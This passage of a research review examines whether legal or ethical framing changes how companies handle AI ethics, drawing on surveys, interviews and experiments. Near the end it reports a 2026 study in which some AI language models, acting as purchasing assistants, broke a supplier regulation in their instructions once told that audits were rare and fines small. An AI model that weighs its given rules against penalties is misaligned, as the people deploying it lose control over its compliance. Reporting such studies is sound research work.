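| Dropped training data because of its principles | +18 | +15 |
| Turned down business because of its principles | +8 (not significant) | +23 |
| Dismissed an employee because of its principles | +5 (not significant) | +10 |
| Considered diversity when choosing training data | +12 (not significant) | +19 |
| Offered training on unconscious bias | +14 (weakly significant) | +5 (not significant) |

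The GDPR doesn't require a company to adopt ethical AI principles, so the 24-point difference may mean that preparing for one law makes other ethics work easier. *Ethics and AI Startups* (2021), a summary of the same research, suggests that start-ups may have learned from the GDPR how to follow rules. That would fit the finding about legal departments, because a start-up that has hired someone to handle one law can ask the same person about later ones. The association was much the same for American and European firms.

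The way the survey measured GDPR experience weakens this reading. A start-up counted as experienced if it had created a job to handle the GDPR, moved resources to it or deleted data because of it. These are firms that acted on the law, and a conscientious founder might both do that and write ethical principles. A start-up that deleted data because of the GDPR may also report the same deletion as a result of its principles, so it can appear on both sides of the comparison. The difference in turning down business, which has no such overlap, was too small to distinguish from chance, although the paper's abstract groups it with the effects of GDPR experience. GDPR experience and the adjustments together explained only about 3% of the variation in which firms had principles.

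The second column offers a comparison that involves no law. Start-ups that got data from a technology firm were more likely to have taken all three costly steps in the table. Bessen and colleagues make no causal claim, but they suggest that technology firms may prefer partners with principles, to reduce their own liability, or may teach their partners about ethics. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), a later survey of 376 start-ups, again linked such relationships to having principles, which 59% of the start-ups had adopted although no law required it. A start-up that needs another company's data has a reason to meet that company's standards, much as a regulated firm has a reason to satisfy its regulator.

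## What teams do when ethics rests on professional values

When no law, customer or business partner requires a change, an ethical concern changes a product only if someone working on it notices the harm and persuades colleagues to act. The result depends on who is on the team, how well they argue and whether a manager agrees. Some teams that work this way have protected users better than the law required. In others, people have kept concerns to themselves because they feared for their jobs or reputations.

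### Designers who went beyond the law

For *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed twelve website and app designers about how they handle privacy. Some described a moral duty to protect users even where no regulation applies. One, with more than twenty years' experience, had worked on a team that chose to go "a little bit above and beyond the regulations" a few years before the GDPR took effect. The designer said, "It wasn't a requirement, but we felt it was the right thing to do."

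The decision came out of long conversations between the designer, a business analyst and the legal team. The team also began doing privacy impact assessments, the kind of advance check that the GDPR would later require for risky uses of data. But lawyers took part in the decision, and the EU adopted the GDPR two years before it took effect, so the team may partly have been preparing for it. The designer was also describing the motive from memory, probably about ten years later.

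The designers traced their concern for privacy to everyday experience. One had to give a phone number to order a coffee and received a stream of marketing texts the same night. Others mentioned a talk by the design director Mike Monteiro, or a boss who told them to consider privacy. The designer with the coffee story had once used "a lot of tricks" to make people sign up for things, and only later learned that the industry calls these dark patterns, meaning interfaces that steer users into choices against their interests. Well-meaning staff can do harm for years without recognising it, which is a reason for a values-led company to train them.

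Yao and colleagues sought out privacy advocates. They found five of their twelve designers through articles the designers had published on privacy, and most of the rest through a LinkedIn call aimed at people interested in it. The interviews therefore show what committed designers try to do, but not how common such designers are. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Widder and Stinson, 2026) examined the job searches of 129 computer science students and recent graduates who had received some ethics education. Most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical and social issues. Someone who takes the best-paid job may still object to a harmful feature, but a company can't assume that its new engineers chose it for its values.

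### How a value becomes a design decision

A designer's values affect the product only if the team discusses them while it can still change the design. Shilton's *Finding Values Levers* uses the term "values levers" for design activities that open conversations about social values and encourage engineers to agree on those values as design criteria. Shilton developed the idea by taking part in two projects, a laboratory that built phone software to track users' locations, habits and behaviour, and the design of a future internet architecture. Once a team has accepted a value as a criterion, its members have to design for it as they would for a budget or a screen size, and nobody has to raise it again at every meeting.

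Some designers in Yao and colleagues' study used activities that fit this description. One wrote ethical principles, including privacy, into the design brief at the start of a project so that developers would consider them later. The privacy impact assessments probably worked similarly. A consultant in Australia questioned a client's sign-up form, which asked people for personal details before they could start a trial, and told the client, "If we don't need to ask, don't ask." The consultant also told clients the story of the coffee and asked whether they wanted their own customers to feel that way.

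A sympathetic leader makes these conversations easier to start. One designer had worked at a company that sent emails without an unsubscribe link. The team leader knew this and did nothing, and the designer began to push back after learning that people in some countries could sue. Elsewhere, a boss asked the same designer to consider users' privacy, and the designer started reading about it. Shilton also describes laboratory leaders as helping to make values levers work. But a laboratory probably has fewer launch deadlines than a company, so its leaders may risk less by encouraging such discussions.

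Shilton and Anderson (2017), in *Blended, not bossy*, compare four ways of assigning responsibility for ethics in a design team:

- the people a product affects take part in the design and speak for their own values
- an expert, called a values advocate, leads discussions about values
- the whole team discusses values as part of its ordinary work
- the company encourages "moral exemplars", people whose conduct others can follow

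Most of the research on technology companies concerns ethics workers, whose role is closest to that of the values advocate.

Designers can suggest a change, but others decide whether to make it. "If it's turned down, it's turned down," one told Yao and colleagues. Designers control what users see, while developers control what happens to the data. Another designer said the chance of having an impact in a big company was "like zero", and a third said that when a team looks for corners to cut, privacy "might be the first thing that goes." At one company, management approved only the legal minimum for a cookie banner. Wong (2025) writes in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that tools that help tech workers consider values usually leave out the company politics that limit what they can do.

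### Ethics workers without authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about the politics of ethics work. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting companies with at least 6,000 employees. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. These refusals may have excluded the most troubled companies, or only the most secretive.

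The ethics workers found product teams friendly, and one said a typical response was "I'm happy to help you." But the teams seldom committed time or money. The ethics workers could not require changes before a launch, and usually had no compulsory review early in development. Many also lacked the staff to label data or test a product for fairness. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

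Ethics workers therefore had to win over teams one at a time. One tried to find out whose opinion mattered most on a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", because the words sounded loaded, and instead offered to help "make a better product". A third had to contact engineers often enough to get an answer without annoying them. Ethics workers put most effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, much as Ahlawat and colleagues found.

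Some managers never consulted their company's ethics staff. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he or she hadn't needed to consult the fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface." Academics had repeatedly criticised that part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but some product managers may not ask these teams for advice because they don't know the teams exist.

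Here, too, ethics workers had few numbers to offer. An intern had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never saw any strong enough. Engineers who tried fairness software wanted to know what score would be good enough, 80% or 85%, but often neither the law nor research gave an answer. A rule that set a passing score could help even an engineer who already wants to do the right thing.

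Reorganisations undid some of the progress. One intern had three bosses in three months. When a company rearranged its teams, ethics workers could lose the relationships they had built, and new colleagues might repeat a project others had already tried.

### Who bears the risk

The interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also show that this work puts the people who do it at risk. Companies promoted staff for launching products and improving metrics, so a person who slowed a launch damaged their own prospects and sometimes their colleagues' too. One interviewee said that arguing loudly for "more brakes" was risky because the company's process had no place for it. Another had founded a company's AI ethics work and then left. This person would have been the one to find any problem that came to light near a launch, and would then in effect have had to become a whistleblower, with "really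 no protections in place."

Many interviewees thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work because they had faced discrimination themselves. One Black woman who had worked at several technology companies often felt obliged to speak up. She described an engineering culture that accepts "tearing people down" in place of thoughtful criticism, and she had to respond to it diplomatically. A company that relies on its employees' consciences may therefore demand the most from those it treats worst.

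These are the ethics workers' own accounts, and product managers might describe the same disputes as reasonable disagreements about priorities. The main finding, that ethics workers rely on persuasion because they lack authority, matches what Ahlawat and colleagues found in 26 interviews. But both studies recruited mainly from large technology companies at about the same time, so they may include some of the same employers.

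Ethics workers who had relied on persuasion mostly wanted more formal backing. A few said their companies now required an impact assessment at the start of development, followed by committee review for sensitive products, and most of these interviewees liked the arrangement. Interviewees generally agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics more seriously, although some feared crude rules, such as one forcing every platform to collect demographic data.

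### What teams feel free to criticise

Employees who are not ethics specialists face a further problem, because they have to judge whether a concern is acceptable before they voice it. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Power and Play* with twelve people in three teams at two multinational companies and, for contrast, four members of an activist group. All four groups had discussed AI ethics before. Each group spent an hour and a half playing a card game in which players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a type of user or an unexpected event and discuss what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from their usual discussions.

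Employees used the idea of "scope" to decide which concerns they could raise. One said that when a colleague mentioned the climate impact of large language models at a big meeting, people were "unwilling" to hear it because the company had told them to use the models. Some engineers dismissed a possible harm as "an edge case, that's never going to happen". The company's ethics tools also narrowed the discussion by focusing more on questions such as whether a system used protected demographic information than on its wider effects on society. Teams concentrated on harms they could measure and fix with a technical change. They felt they had some power over how to build a product, but little over whether to build it.

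*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that whether a company should develop a particular tool at all is a question of business ethics, which developers should not have to settle. This division of labour is reasonable if someone senior does settle the question. Otherwise, the people who know most about the tool have no accepted way to object to it.

What people were willing to say also depended on who was present. One woman saved her disagreements for "when I feel most passionately" after people at work told her she was too negative. Another doubted her own judgment if an engineer with twenty years at the company disagreed. A third discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group, but raised the loss of jobs to AI only with colleagues who seemed interested. Several people felt freer in the game because no manager was listening and nothing they said would affect their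 pay. In the one team that played with its manager, members said they could speak openly, and one explained that their experience on a formal ethics team had made them peers. People can speak openly in front of a manager, but a team probably needs years to build that kind of trust.

During one session, a man told his teammates for the first time that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator, even though the team worked on physical systems and often discussed safety. A team that relies on its members' judgment needs to hear about experiences like this.

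Widder and colleagues doubt that such games change products directly. One player had seen people discuss hypothetical cases openly, then turn defensive when the talk moved to their own projects. The same team expected resistance if the game became a compulsory step before release. The researchers think games are more useful for helping people find colleagues who share their concerns. They also cite an earlier study in which workers feared that raising fairness would get them "labeled a troublemaker", and a checklist gave them a legitimate reason to raise it. A formal requirement can protect people who act on their values, though mainly when they raise issues on the list.

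With only sixteen participants, *Power and Play* can't show how common these limits are. But at least two of the three corporate teams assessed products for ethical problems as part of their job, so ordinary product teams, whose members have less reason to raise such problems, probably feel more restricted.

### Whether professional codes change decisions

A professional code might embolden a hesitant employee, but only if it influences what people decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has this influence. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested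 on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas, mostly drawn from real questions developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The dilemmas covered topics such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any dilemma, for students or professionals. Leaving out the two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

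The result is weaker than it looks, because with about fifty professionals in each group, a test like this would reliably detect only a gap of nearly thirty percentage points in how many people chose an answer. On the dilemma about user data, 28% of students who had seen the code chose one of the actions, against 44% of those who had not, and even that gap was not statistically significant. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work.

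*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) nevertheless cites the finding as evidence that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour. The experiment did not observe behaviour, so it can't support so broad a claim. McNamara and colleagues also list several studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and others that found no effect.

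A later trial had a similar result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to two groups and presented the ACM code to one of them in a multimedia format. The groups' answers to ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morals did not differ measurably. The researchers describe their method as passive and suggest testing more active ways of teaching a code. Together, the two trials make it unlikely that showing people a code once has a large effect on what they say they would do. Neither trial tested a code that a team discusses regularly or that an employer enforces.

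One result from a 2018 experiment suggests that examples may influence people more than principles do. A dilemma in the experiment resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal when asked afterwards whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them was willing to write such software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. The researchers had not assigned anyone to know about the scandal, so the students who mentioned it may already have paid more attention to ethics. Experience in the profession evidently does not guarantee a refusal, since the published answers imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written the software, compared with 12 of the 63 students.

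According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), neither the ACM nor the IEEE, another large professional body for engineers, can meaningfully punish members who breach its code. That may matter most where colleagues behave unethically. Koetz (2025), in a study of business in general, found that rules do not work in such workplaces unless a policy of punishment supports them. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* recommends that engineers practise ethical deliberation instead of relying on codes. But the teams in *Power and Play* already deliberated, and many of their members still held back.

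### The charge of ethics washing

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing object to ethics jobs as well as published principles. Some say that companies hire ethicists to protect their reputation and keep ethical debate under corporate control. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* describes company principles as "toothless", because neither the principles nor the boards that oversee them can stop a project. It also criticizes them as vague. A 2019 analysis found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide that largely agreed on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but the paper argues that such broad agreement hides the real disputes about what technology companies should do.

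In a 2019 article, as Ali and colleagues summarise it, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd argue that three beliefs common in technology companies get in the way of ethics work: that technology can solve social problems, that the most able people rise to the top, and that markets should decide. Ethics staff who work within these beliefs may fix many small faults and still be unable to pursue a more just use of data and algorithms. On this view, even a sincere ethics programme can leave a company's business model unchanged.

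Ali and colleagues think the charge of ethics washing is too simple, and describe what they saw as decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policies and what its teams do. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, because executives may believe in the principles they publish while rewarding only launches and revenue. The ethics workers also got some changes made, though unevenly, which would be hard to explain if their jobs existed only for show. This is a better defence of the workers than of their employers, since Ali and colleagues themselves suggest that the workers' lack of authority may reflect the symbolic purpose of the job. A company could answer the charge by letting its ethics staff delay a launch, even though it would lose something by doing so.

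Two well-known departures from Google made ethics workers elsewhere more cautious or gave critics of technology companies more evidence. Meredith Whittaker left after organising against military drone technology and the company's handling of sexual harassment. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had raised concerns about the bias and environmental impact of ever-larger language models, left in 2020. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru, a Black woman, as proof of the risk marginalised people take in this field. Widder and colleagues see both cases as a sign that technology companies accept only some kinds of direct criticism.

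Ali and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and warn against relying on individuals instead of collective action and structural reform. An employer can withdraw protection it has granted, just as it can withdraw an ethics team's budget. Protection in law gives employees who object on grounds of conscience legal backing, even when no law covers the harm they object to.

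## What experiments show about rules, names and penalties

A researcher could test whether the word "regulation" changes what product teams do by asking several hundred teams to repair the same common fault. Half the teams, chosen at random, would hear that the law requires the repair, and the other half that users deserve it. Both halves would face the same law and company procedures, so only the legal framing could explain a difference in how many teams made the repair.

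No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling ethics work "regulation" changes what real product teams do. Controlled experiments of any kind are rare in this field, which may be partly because academics do most of the research and seldom get to run trials inside a company. About 87% of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had academic authors, and about 20% had authors from industry.

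*"Sorry for bugging you so much"* (2025) reports an experiment in which 30 professional developers did programming tasks in a laboratory. One group read nothing about privacy. Another read that its solution had to comply with privacy regulations and protect users' data, and a third got the same instruction and could also chat with a privacy expert. The experiment compares giving an instruction with giving none, and the instruction combines the law with concern for users, so the results can't show whether calling privacy a regulation changes what developers do. Evidence on wording has to come from surveys of managers, letters to website owners, and games that students play for small sums.

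### Managers who read about AI rules

The closest test with people who make decisions about AI is *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), a working paper that its four authors later published as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees, in healthcare, retail and wholesale, or transport. Every manager began with the same paragraph on the spread of AI. About a fifth then read a control text, which mentioned transparency, biased data, safety and privacy as matters that managers would need to think about, without any reference to law. The rest read about one of four kinds of regulation:

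- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress under which firms would have to report how their AI systems affect safety, fairness and privacy
- the plans of their own industry's regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights, which already applies to companies that use AI
- the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was due to take effect in January 2020

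The control text also raised ethical issues, so the experiment comes fairly close to comparing legal framing with ethical framing. The managers then stated how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, from none to ten or more. They also divided an AI budget among six purposes and rated the importance of five ethical issues. The table shows the differences from the control group, adjusted for manager and firm characteristics.

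| What managers read about | Processes planned for AI | Budget share for AI strategy (points) | Issues rated as more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act | -0.55 | +3.0 | Safety |
| Their industry's regulator | -0.39 (not significant) | +2.2 (weakly significant) | Safety, transparency |
| Existing law | -0.62 | +2.7 (weakly significant) | Safety, privacy |
| The California privacy law | -0.44 | +0.4 (not significant) | Safety, privacy |

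Managers planned to use AI in 3.4 processes on average, and reading about the general bill cut that number by about 16%. Reading about existing law cut it by about 18%. Because the text didn't change the managers' duties under that law, this is the experiment's best evidence that legal framing has an effect of its own. Lee and colleagues suggest that managers had not been thinking about the law, and that the reminder made them uncertain about how courts would apply it to AI.

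The bill's terms support the same conclusion. Congress had not passed it, but most of the researchers' texts gave 2020 as the date for new rules. The bill would have covered firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts, or with personal information on more than a million consumers. Yet the fall in plans came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million, most of which the bill presumably would not have covered. Their managers may not have known about these limits, in which case they were reacting to the idea of a law that would not have applied to them.

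The data don't really support Lee and colleagues' other conclusion, that rules from an industry's own regulator discourage AI less than a general law does. The falls were 0.39 and 0.55 processes respectively, and the gap between them is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either figure.

### More concern, fewer plans

The published article reports that information about regulation made managers attach more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency. The working paper's detailed results are less consistent. Only concern about safety rose under all four legal texts. Concern about bias rose only under the text on the industry's regulator, and that result was weakly significant. Four texts and five issues gave twenty comparisons, so one or two weak results could easily come from chance.

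The general bill told managers that they would have to report on bias, discrimination and privacy, but those who read it rated these issues about as important as the control group did. The control text had already mentioned biased data and privacy, so the legal duty seems to have added almost nothing to a plain reminder. Results for safety were different, even though the control text mentioned it too. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* suggests that managers find safety easier to assess and quantify than bias or transparency.

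The survey also has some bearing on crowding out, in which attaching a penalty or payment to an act weakens a person's moral motive for it. If legal framing crowded out managers' moral motives, they might start to regard AI ethics as the regulator's job. About 39% of the managers surveyed said managers were primarily responsible for ethical issues in their firm's AI, and about 17% said the government was. Reading the legal texts mostly left these beliefs unchanged. The one discouraging sign is that retail managers who read about the general bill rated privacy as less important than the control group did. Lee and colleagues think this could be an anomaly, or that clearer rules gave managers less to worry about. An anomaly seems more likely, because splitting the results by industry meant making many more comparisons.

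More concern and fewer AI projects don't necessarily mean better products. The survey measured how many processes managers would use AI in, not whether they would keep a system and repair it. A manager who drops an AI hiring tool after reading about the law may protect applicants, or may return the decision to a recruiter with the same biases.

The budget answers are also hard to interpret. The general bill raised the share for AI strategy by three percentage points, from an average of about 15%, while the share for training existing employees fell by slightly more than two points, a weakly significant change. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that regulation makes firms "think", but the strategy money could pay for either an ethics review or a consultant's advice on avoiding liability.

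All these answers are statements of intent from an online panel whose members took about seven minutes on average. Some look unreliable. About 22% of the managers reported annual revenue below $1 million, although every firm was supposed to have at least 50 employees, which would mean less than $20,000 per employee. The researchers suspected that some managers had given their budgets in thousands of dollars. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, since careless managers should be equally common in each. But it can't show that a manager who plans one fewer AI project in a survey will cancel a real one.

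### Ethical arguments and the fear of lawsuits

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested ethical arguments directly. They ran two online studies, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Every participant read two short business cases, one about using AI to hire staff at a technology company and one about using it to approve loans. Each case ended with evidence that the algorithm produced unequal results, between men and women in the first study and between racial groups in the second. Participants then recommended either adopting the AI or keeping the existing process.

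Between the two cases, a third of the people in the first study read a *Fortune* essay that presents bias in AI as inescapable. Another third read a *Harvard Business Review* essay arguing that an algorithm with some bias may still be fairer than the people it replaces. The rest read no essay. Cowgill and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Both essays had modest effects. The *Fortune* essay lowered recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and the *Harvard Business Review* essay raised them by 0.19.

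Managers who read that bias was inescapable also thought lawsuits or bad publicity more likely, by 0.19 of a standard deviation, while readers of the other essay thought them less likely. Cowgill and colleagues believe that this fear explains much of the change in recommendations. If they are right, an ethics worker who talks only about fairness may persuade a manager because the manager is privately thinking about legal risk. That would make it hard to separate the effects of ethical and legal language, even in an experiment inside a company. However, the survey asked about lawsuits and publicity in one question, so the managers may have been worried about publicity rather than lawsuits.

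In both cases the researchers took the figures from earlier work in which the algorithm produced smaller gaps between groups than the existing process did. The *Fortune* essay still turned managers against the algorithm and made them less likely to look at the figures for the existing process before deciding. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human judgments are harder to audit, so returning to them may reduce a company's legal risk without reducing discrimination. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, legal framing also made managers back away from AI. Neither experiment gives a reason to think that people were treated more fairly as a result.

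The second study by Cowgill and colleagues tests the effect of presentation more cleanly. Participants read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. Some received a version that repeated the same claims in mathematical notation, looked like a scientific paper and came from a physicist instead of a sociologist. This presentation strengthened the effect of a favourable report on recommendations by 0.27 of a standard deviation, and that of an unfavourable report by 0.21. The study can't separate the effect of the notation from that of the physicist, but it shows that managers respond to signs of authority as well as to content. A memo from the legal department probably gains influence in the same way.

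Engineers may respond to plainer appeals. According to Cowgill and colleagues, a separate field experiment found that simple reminders about algorithmic bias were among the most effective ways to get engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer. That result favours ethical language, and it concerns a change to a product rather than an opinion about one. But the engineers were already working on the algorithm, and reminding someone who can fix the problem is a smaller request than asking a product manager to postpone a launch.

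### Letters to website owners

The best field evidence on legal wording comes from outside product teams. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found that 12.7% used Google Analytics without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses. The data protection authorities regard this as a breach of the GDPR, and a German court had recently ruled the same way.

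The researchers chose 4,594 owners of such sites and kept some of them as a control group. In July 2019 they wrote to the others by letter or email. The messages came from a private citizen, a university's computer science group or a university's law group. All the owners had the same legal duty, but the researchers assigned the wording of the messages at random. Some owners were told that the fault harmed their visitors' privacy, with no mention of law. Others were told that it breached the GDPR, and a third group was also warned of fines of up to 4% of annual turnover.

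| What the owner read | Share who fixed the fault within about five weeks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 7% |
| The fault harms visitors' privacy | 30% |
| The fault breaches the GDPR | 43% |
| The fault breaches the GDPR, and fines can follow | 50% |

The ethical message alone roughly quadrupled the rate of repair, which suggests that many owners were willing to act once they knew about the fault. Only about 13% of owners who later answered a survey had known about it. Mentioning the law added 13 percentage points, and mentioning fines added another six or seven. All the differences between the three messages are statistically significant.

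Owners were also more likely to fix the fault when the message came from the law group than when it came from the computer scientists, 45% against 39%. In the survey, owners found the private citizen the least trustworthy sender, yet they acted on the citizen's messages about as often as on the computer scientists'. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients considered whether the sender could and would cause them trouble. In Germany, a stranger's letter could easily look like the first step towards a legal claim, because competitors may send website owners formal warnings and charge them for the cost.

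After two months, 76% of website owners who had received a letter from the law group about the GDPR and fines had fixed the fault, compared with 34% of those who had received an email from the computer scientists about privacy. Seven months after the study ended, about 95% of the sites that had become compliant still were. These results are stronger evidence than a survey of intentions because they show what owners did while the law stayed the same.

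The experiment nonetheless gave legal language some advantages. Maass and colleagues concede that the setting does little for privacy, so the ethical message made a weak case while the legal one described a real risk. Only the legal messages mentioned that the fault was illegal. Owners who learned this had a new reason to act, and might have responded to the same fact in gentler words. The experiment therefore compared mentioning a law with not mentioning it, which is a bigger change than renaming the same request.

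A month after the first message, the researchers meant to send reminders in the original wording. By mistake, they sent the version about fines to every owner who had received a letter from the law group and had not yet acted. Of those who had read about fines from the start, 45% then fixed the fault, compared with 32% of those who had first read only about the GDPR and 30% of those who had first read only about privacy.

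This result is surprising, since the warning about fines was new to the second and third of these groups. Maass and colleagues have no firm explanation, but think that some people recognised the letterhead and didn't read the reminder closely. For an ethics worker, the result hints that a legal argument works less well after an ethical appeal has failed than it would have at the start. The evidence is only tentative because the researchers had no control group for the accident.

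### The name of a game

Psychologists have a simpler way to test the effect of a name: they change only the name. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play it under two names. About two thirds of those told it was the Community Game cooperated, compared with about one third of those told it was the Wall Street Game.

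Before the game, people who knew the students predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions were almost useless. A second experiment, in which flight instructors made predictions about Israeli trainee pilots, had similar results. If this holds for companies, the way a manager introduces a request might matter more than whether team members have a reputation for being ethical.

Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects*, repeated the test with a Community Game and a Stock Market Game and again found more cooperation under the community name. But the difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own choice, and when the players moved one after the other. If the name made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in these versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that the name changes what each player expects the other to do.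 Anna Dreber and colleagues (2013) supported this reading with the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no say. Changing the labels made no difference.

This suggests a plausible way for the word "regulation" to affect teams that has little to do with fear of punishment. A product team that postpones a launch to fix a fault may lose ground to other teams and companies that don't. If everyone hears that the fix is a legal requirement, each team can expect the others to make it too, and so expects to lose less ground by delaying. An appeal to values doesn't create that expectation unless the team already trusts its rivals to share those values. If this explanation is right, the word should matter most when teams don't know what the others will do, and hardly at all to a product manager whose rivals have already shipped.

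The experiments don't test whether calling ethics "regulation" changes what teams do. The names "Community" and "Wall Street" each suggest a kind of relationship, and neither corresponds to "regulation". A legal name might suggest that everyone will cooperate, or that everyone will do the minimum.

### Fines and weak penalties

Legal language usually comes with a penalty, and penalties can backfire. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked people to play managers in an industry whose members had agreed to limit their pollution. Participants who were told that the industry would carry out inspections, with a small chance of a small fine, kept to the agreement less than those who faced no inspections.

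The weak penalty had led more people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one, and they compared the cost of obeying with the likely fine. In a further study, the strength of the penalty mattered only to people who saw a business decision. A company that moves its staff from values to rules therefore needs penalties large enough to persuade people who now see compliance as a business decision. If it can't provide them, it may do better to leave the matter to conscience.

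The best-known field experiment is Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, roughly three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals about doubled over the following weeks and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine some months later. There was no comparable increase at the four centres that never introduced a fine.

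The usual explanation is crowding out, meaning that parents felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until they could pay for the extra time. Another possible explanation is that parents hadn't known what a centre might do to someone who was often late, and learned from the three-dollar fine that the consequences were mild. An ethics programme could fail in either way. Staff might come to feel that a penalty settles the matter, or they might learn from it how little the company cares.

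Both explanations must account for the German letters, in which mentioning fines increased compliance. A fine of up to 4% of turnover is a much more serious threat than one of 10 shekels. The parents knew exactly what lateness cost, while the website owners read about a maximum fine and had to guess how often regulators impose it. The German message also made clear that the owner had broken the law, and a fine is easier to treat as a fee when there is no finding of fault. *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) describes the same worry in American securities enforcement, where companies can settle without admitting fault and critics fear that the fine becomes a "cost of business".

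*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reproduced the day-care effect in software. The study used twelve AI language models as purchasing assistants for a simulated company. Their instructions included an environmental regulation that "requires" certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. With the rule alone, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time.

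The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still obeyed in every trial. Compliance fell sharply in others, from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for its smaller Gemma 4 31B. These results are a weak guide to human motives, because the models learned from human writing, which includes much about fines and prices. But they are relevant to companies that hand routine decisions to such systems. A compliance officer who includes the size of a small fine in the instructions may weaken the rule.

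The wording of the rule affected the models too. When the instructions said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, without a word like "requires", eleven of the twelve models chose certified suppliers less often than under the command. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate fell from 100% to 60%. The neutral sentence, as Okamoto and colleagues quote it, also doesn't mention the certificate, so some models may not have known what the regulation required. An engineer who hears only a vague mention of a regulation may not know either. Legal framing probably needs to state specifically what the law requires.

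### "We" in a code of conduct

In *The Ethical Perils of Personal, Communal Relations*, Maryam Kouchaki, Francesca Gino and Yuval Feldman (2019) compared codes of conduct that use "we" with codes that use impersonal words such as "employees" or "members". Across laboratory and field experiments with 1,443 participants, people who read the "we" version saw the group as warmer and behaved more dishonestly. The researchers argue that a warm group seems more likely to forgive. They also found a link between "we" language and misconduct in a set of large American companies.

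This finding needs independent replication more than the others. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. If the result holds, it favours impersonal wording, though not necessarily legal wording. It is also compatible with the surveys of ethics programmes, in which employees responded to fair treatment and to leaders who kept to the same rules. A company can offer both without using family-like language.

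### From a student game to a launch

In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish choice hurts the other player, who also makes a choice and can often retaliate in the next round, whereas the users harmed by a product launch usually have no part in the decision. The game is a better model of two rival teams that would each accept a delay if the other did. Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment about polluting factories is closer to a launch, because the harm falls on outsiders, obeying costs money and inspections are rare. But each participant decided alone, in a single session, with no career at stake.

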